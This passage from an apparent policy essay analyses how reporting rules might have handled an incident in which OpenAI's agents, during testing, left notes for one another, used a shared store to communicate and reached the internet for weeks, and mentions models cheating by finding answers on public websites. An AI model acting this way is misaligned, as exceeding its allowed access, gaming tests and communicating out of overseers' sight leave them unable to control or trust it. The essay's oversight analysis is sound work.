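A reporting duty would have made the least difference with the late-May observation. The team saw agents break a rule, but models taking shortcuts often do that. OpenAI writes that most such cheating is simple, such as finding answers on public websites. In a bundled report, the late-May case would have been one line in a long list, perhaps "agents left notes for one another and reached the internet". An official reading that line in June would have had no more reason than OpenAI's own staff to foresee an attack from it.

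A stricter deadline cannot fix the problem in late May, because the team did not understand what it had seen and so was not holding back a report. Starting the clock then would make OpenAI's report late, which may be a fair basis for a penalty, but a penalty would not give a team that understanding. The penalty could even lead companies to discourage staff from writing down odd behaviour.

A rule requiring every team to enter boundary crossings in one shared internal log, and responders to search it whenever they opened an incident, could have helped. Under such a rule, the responders who took the store offline on 5 July would probably have found two earlier entries about it. They would have learned, two days before the tests resumed, that agents had been using the store for weeks to communicate and to reach the internet.
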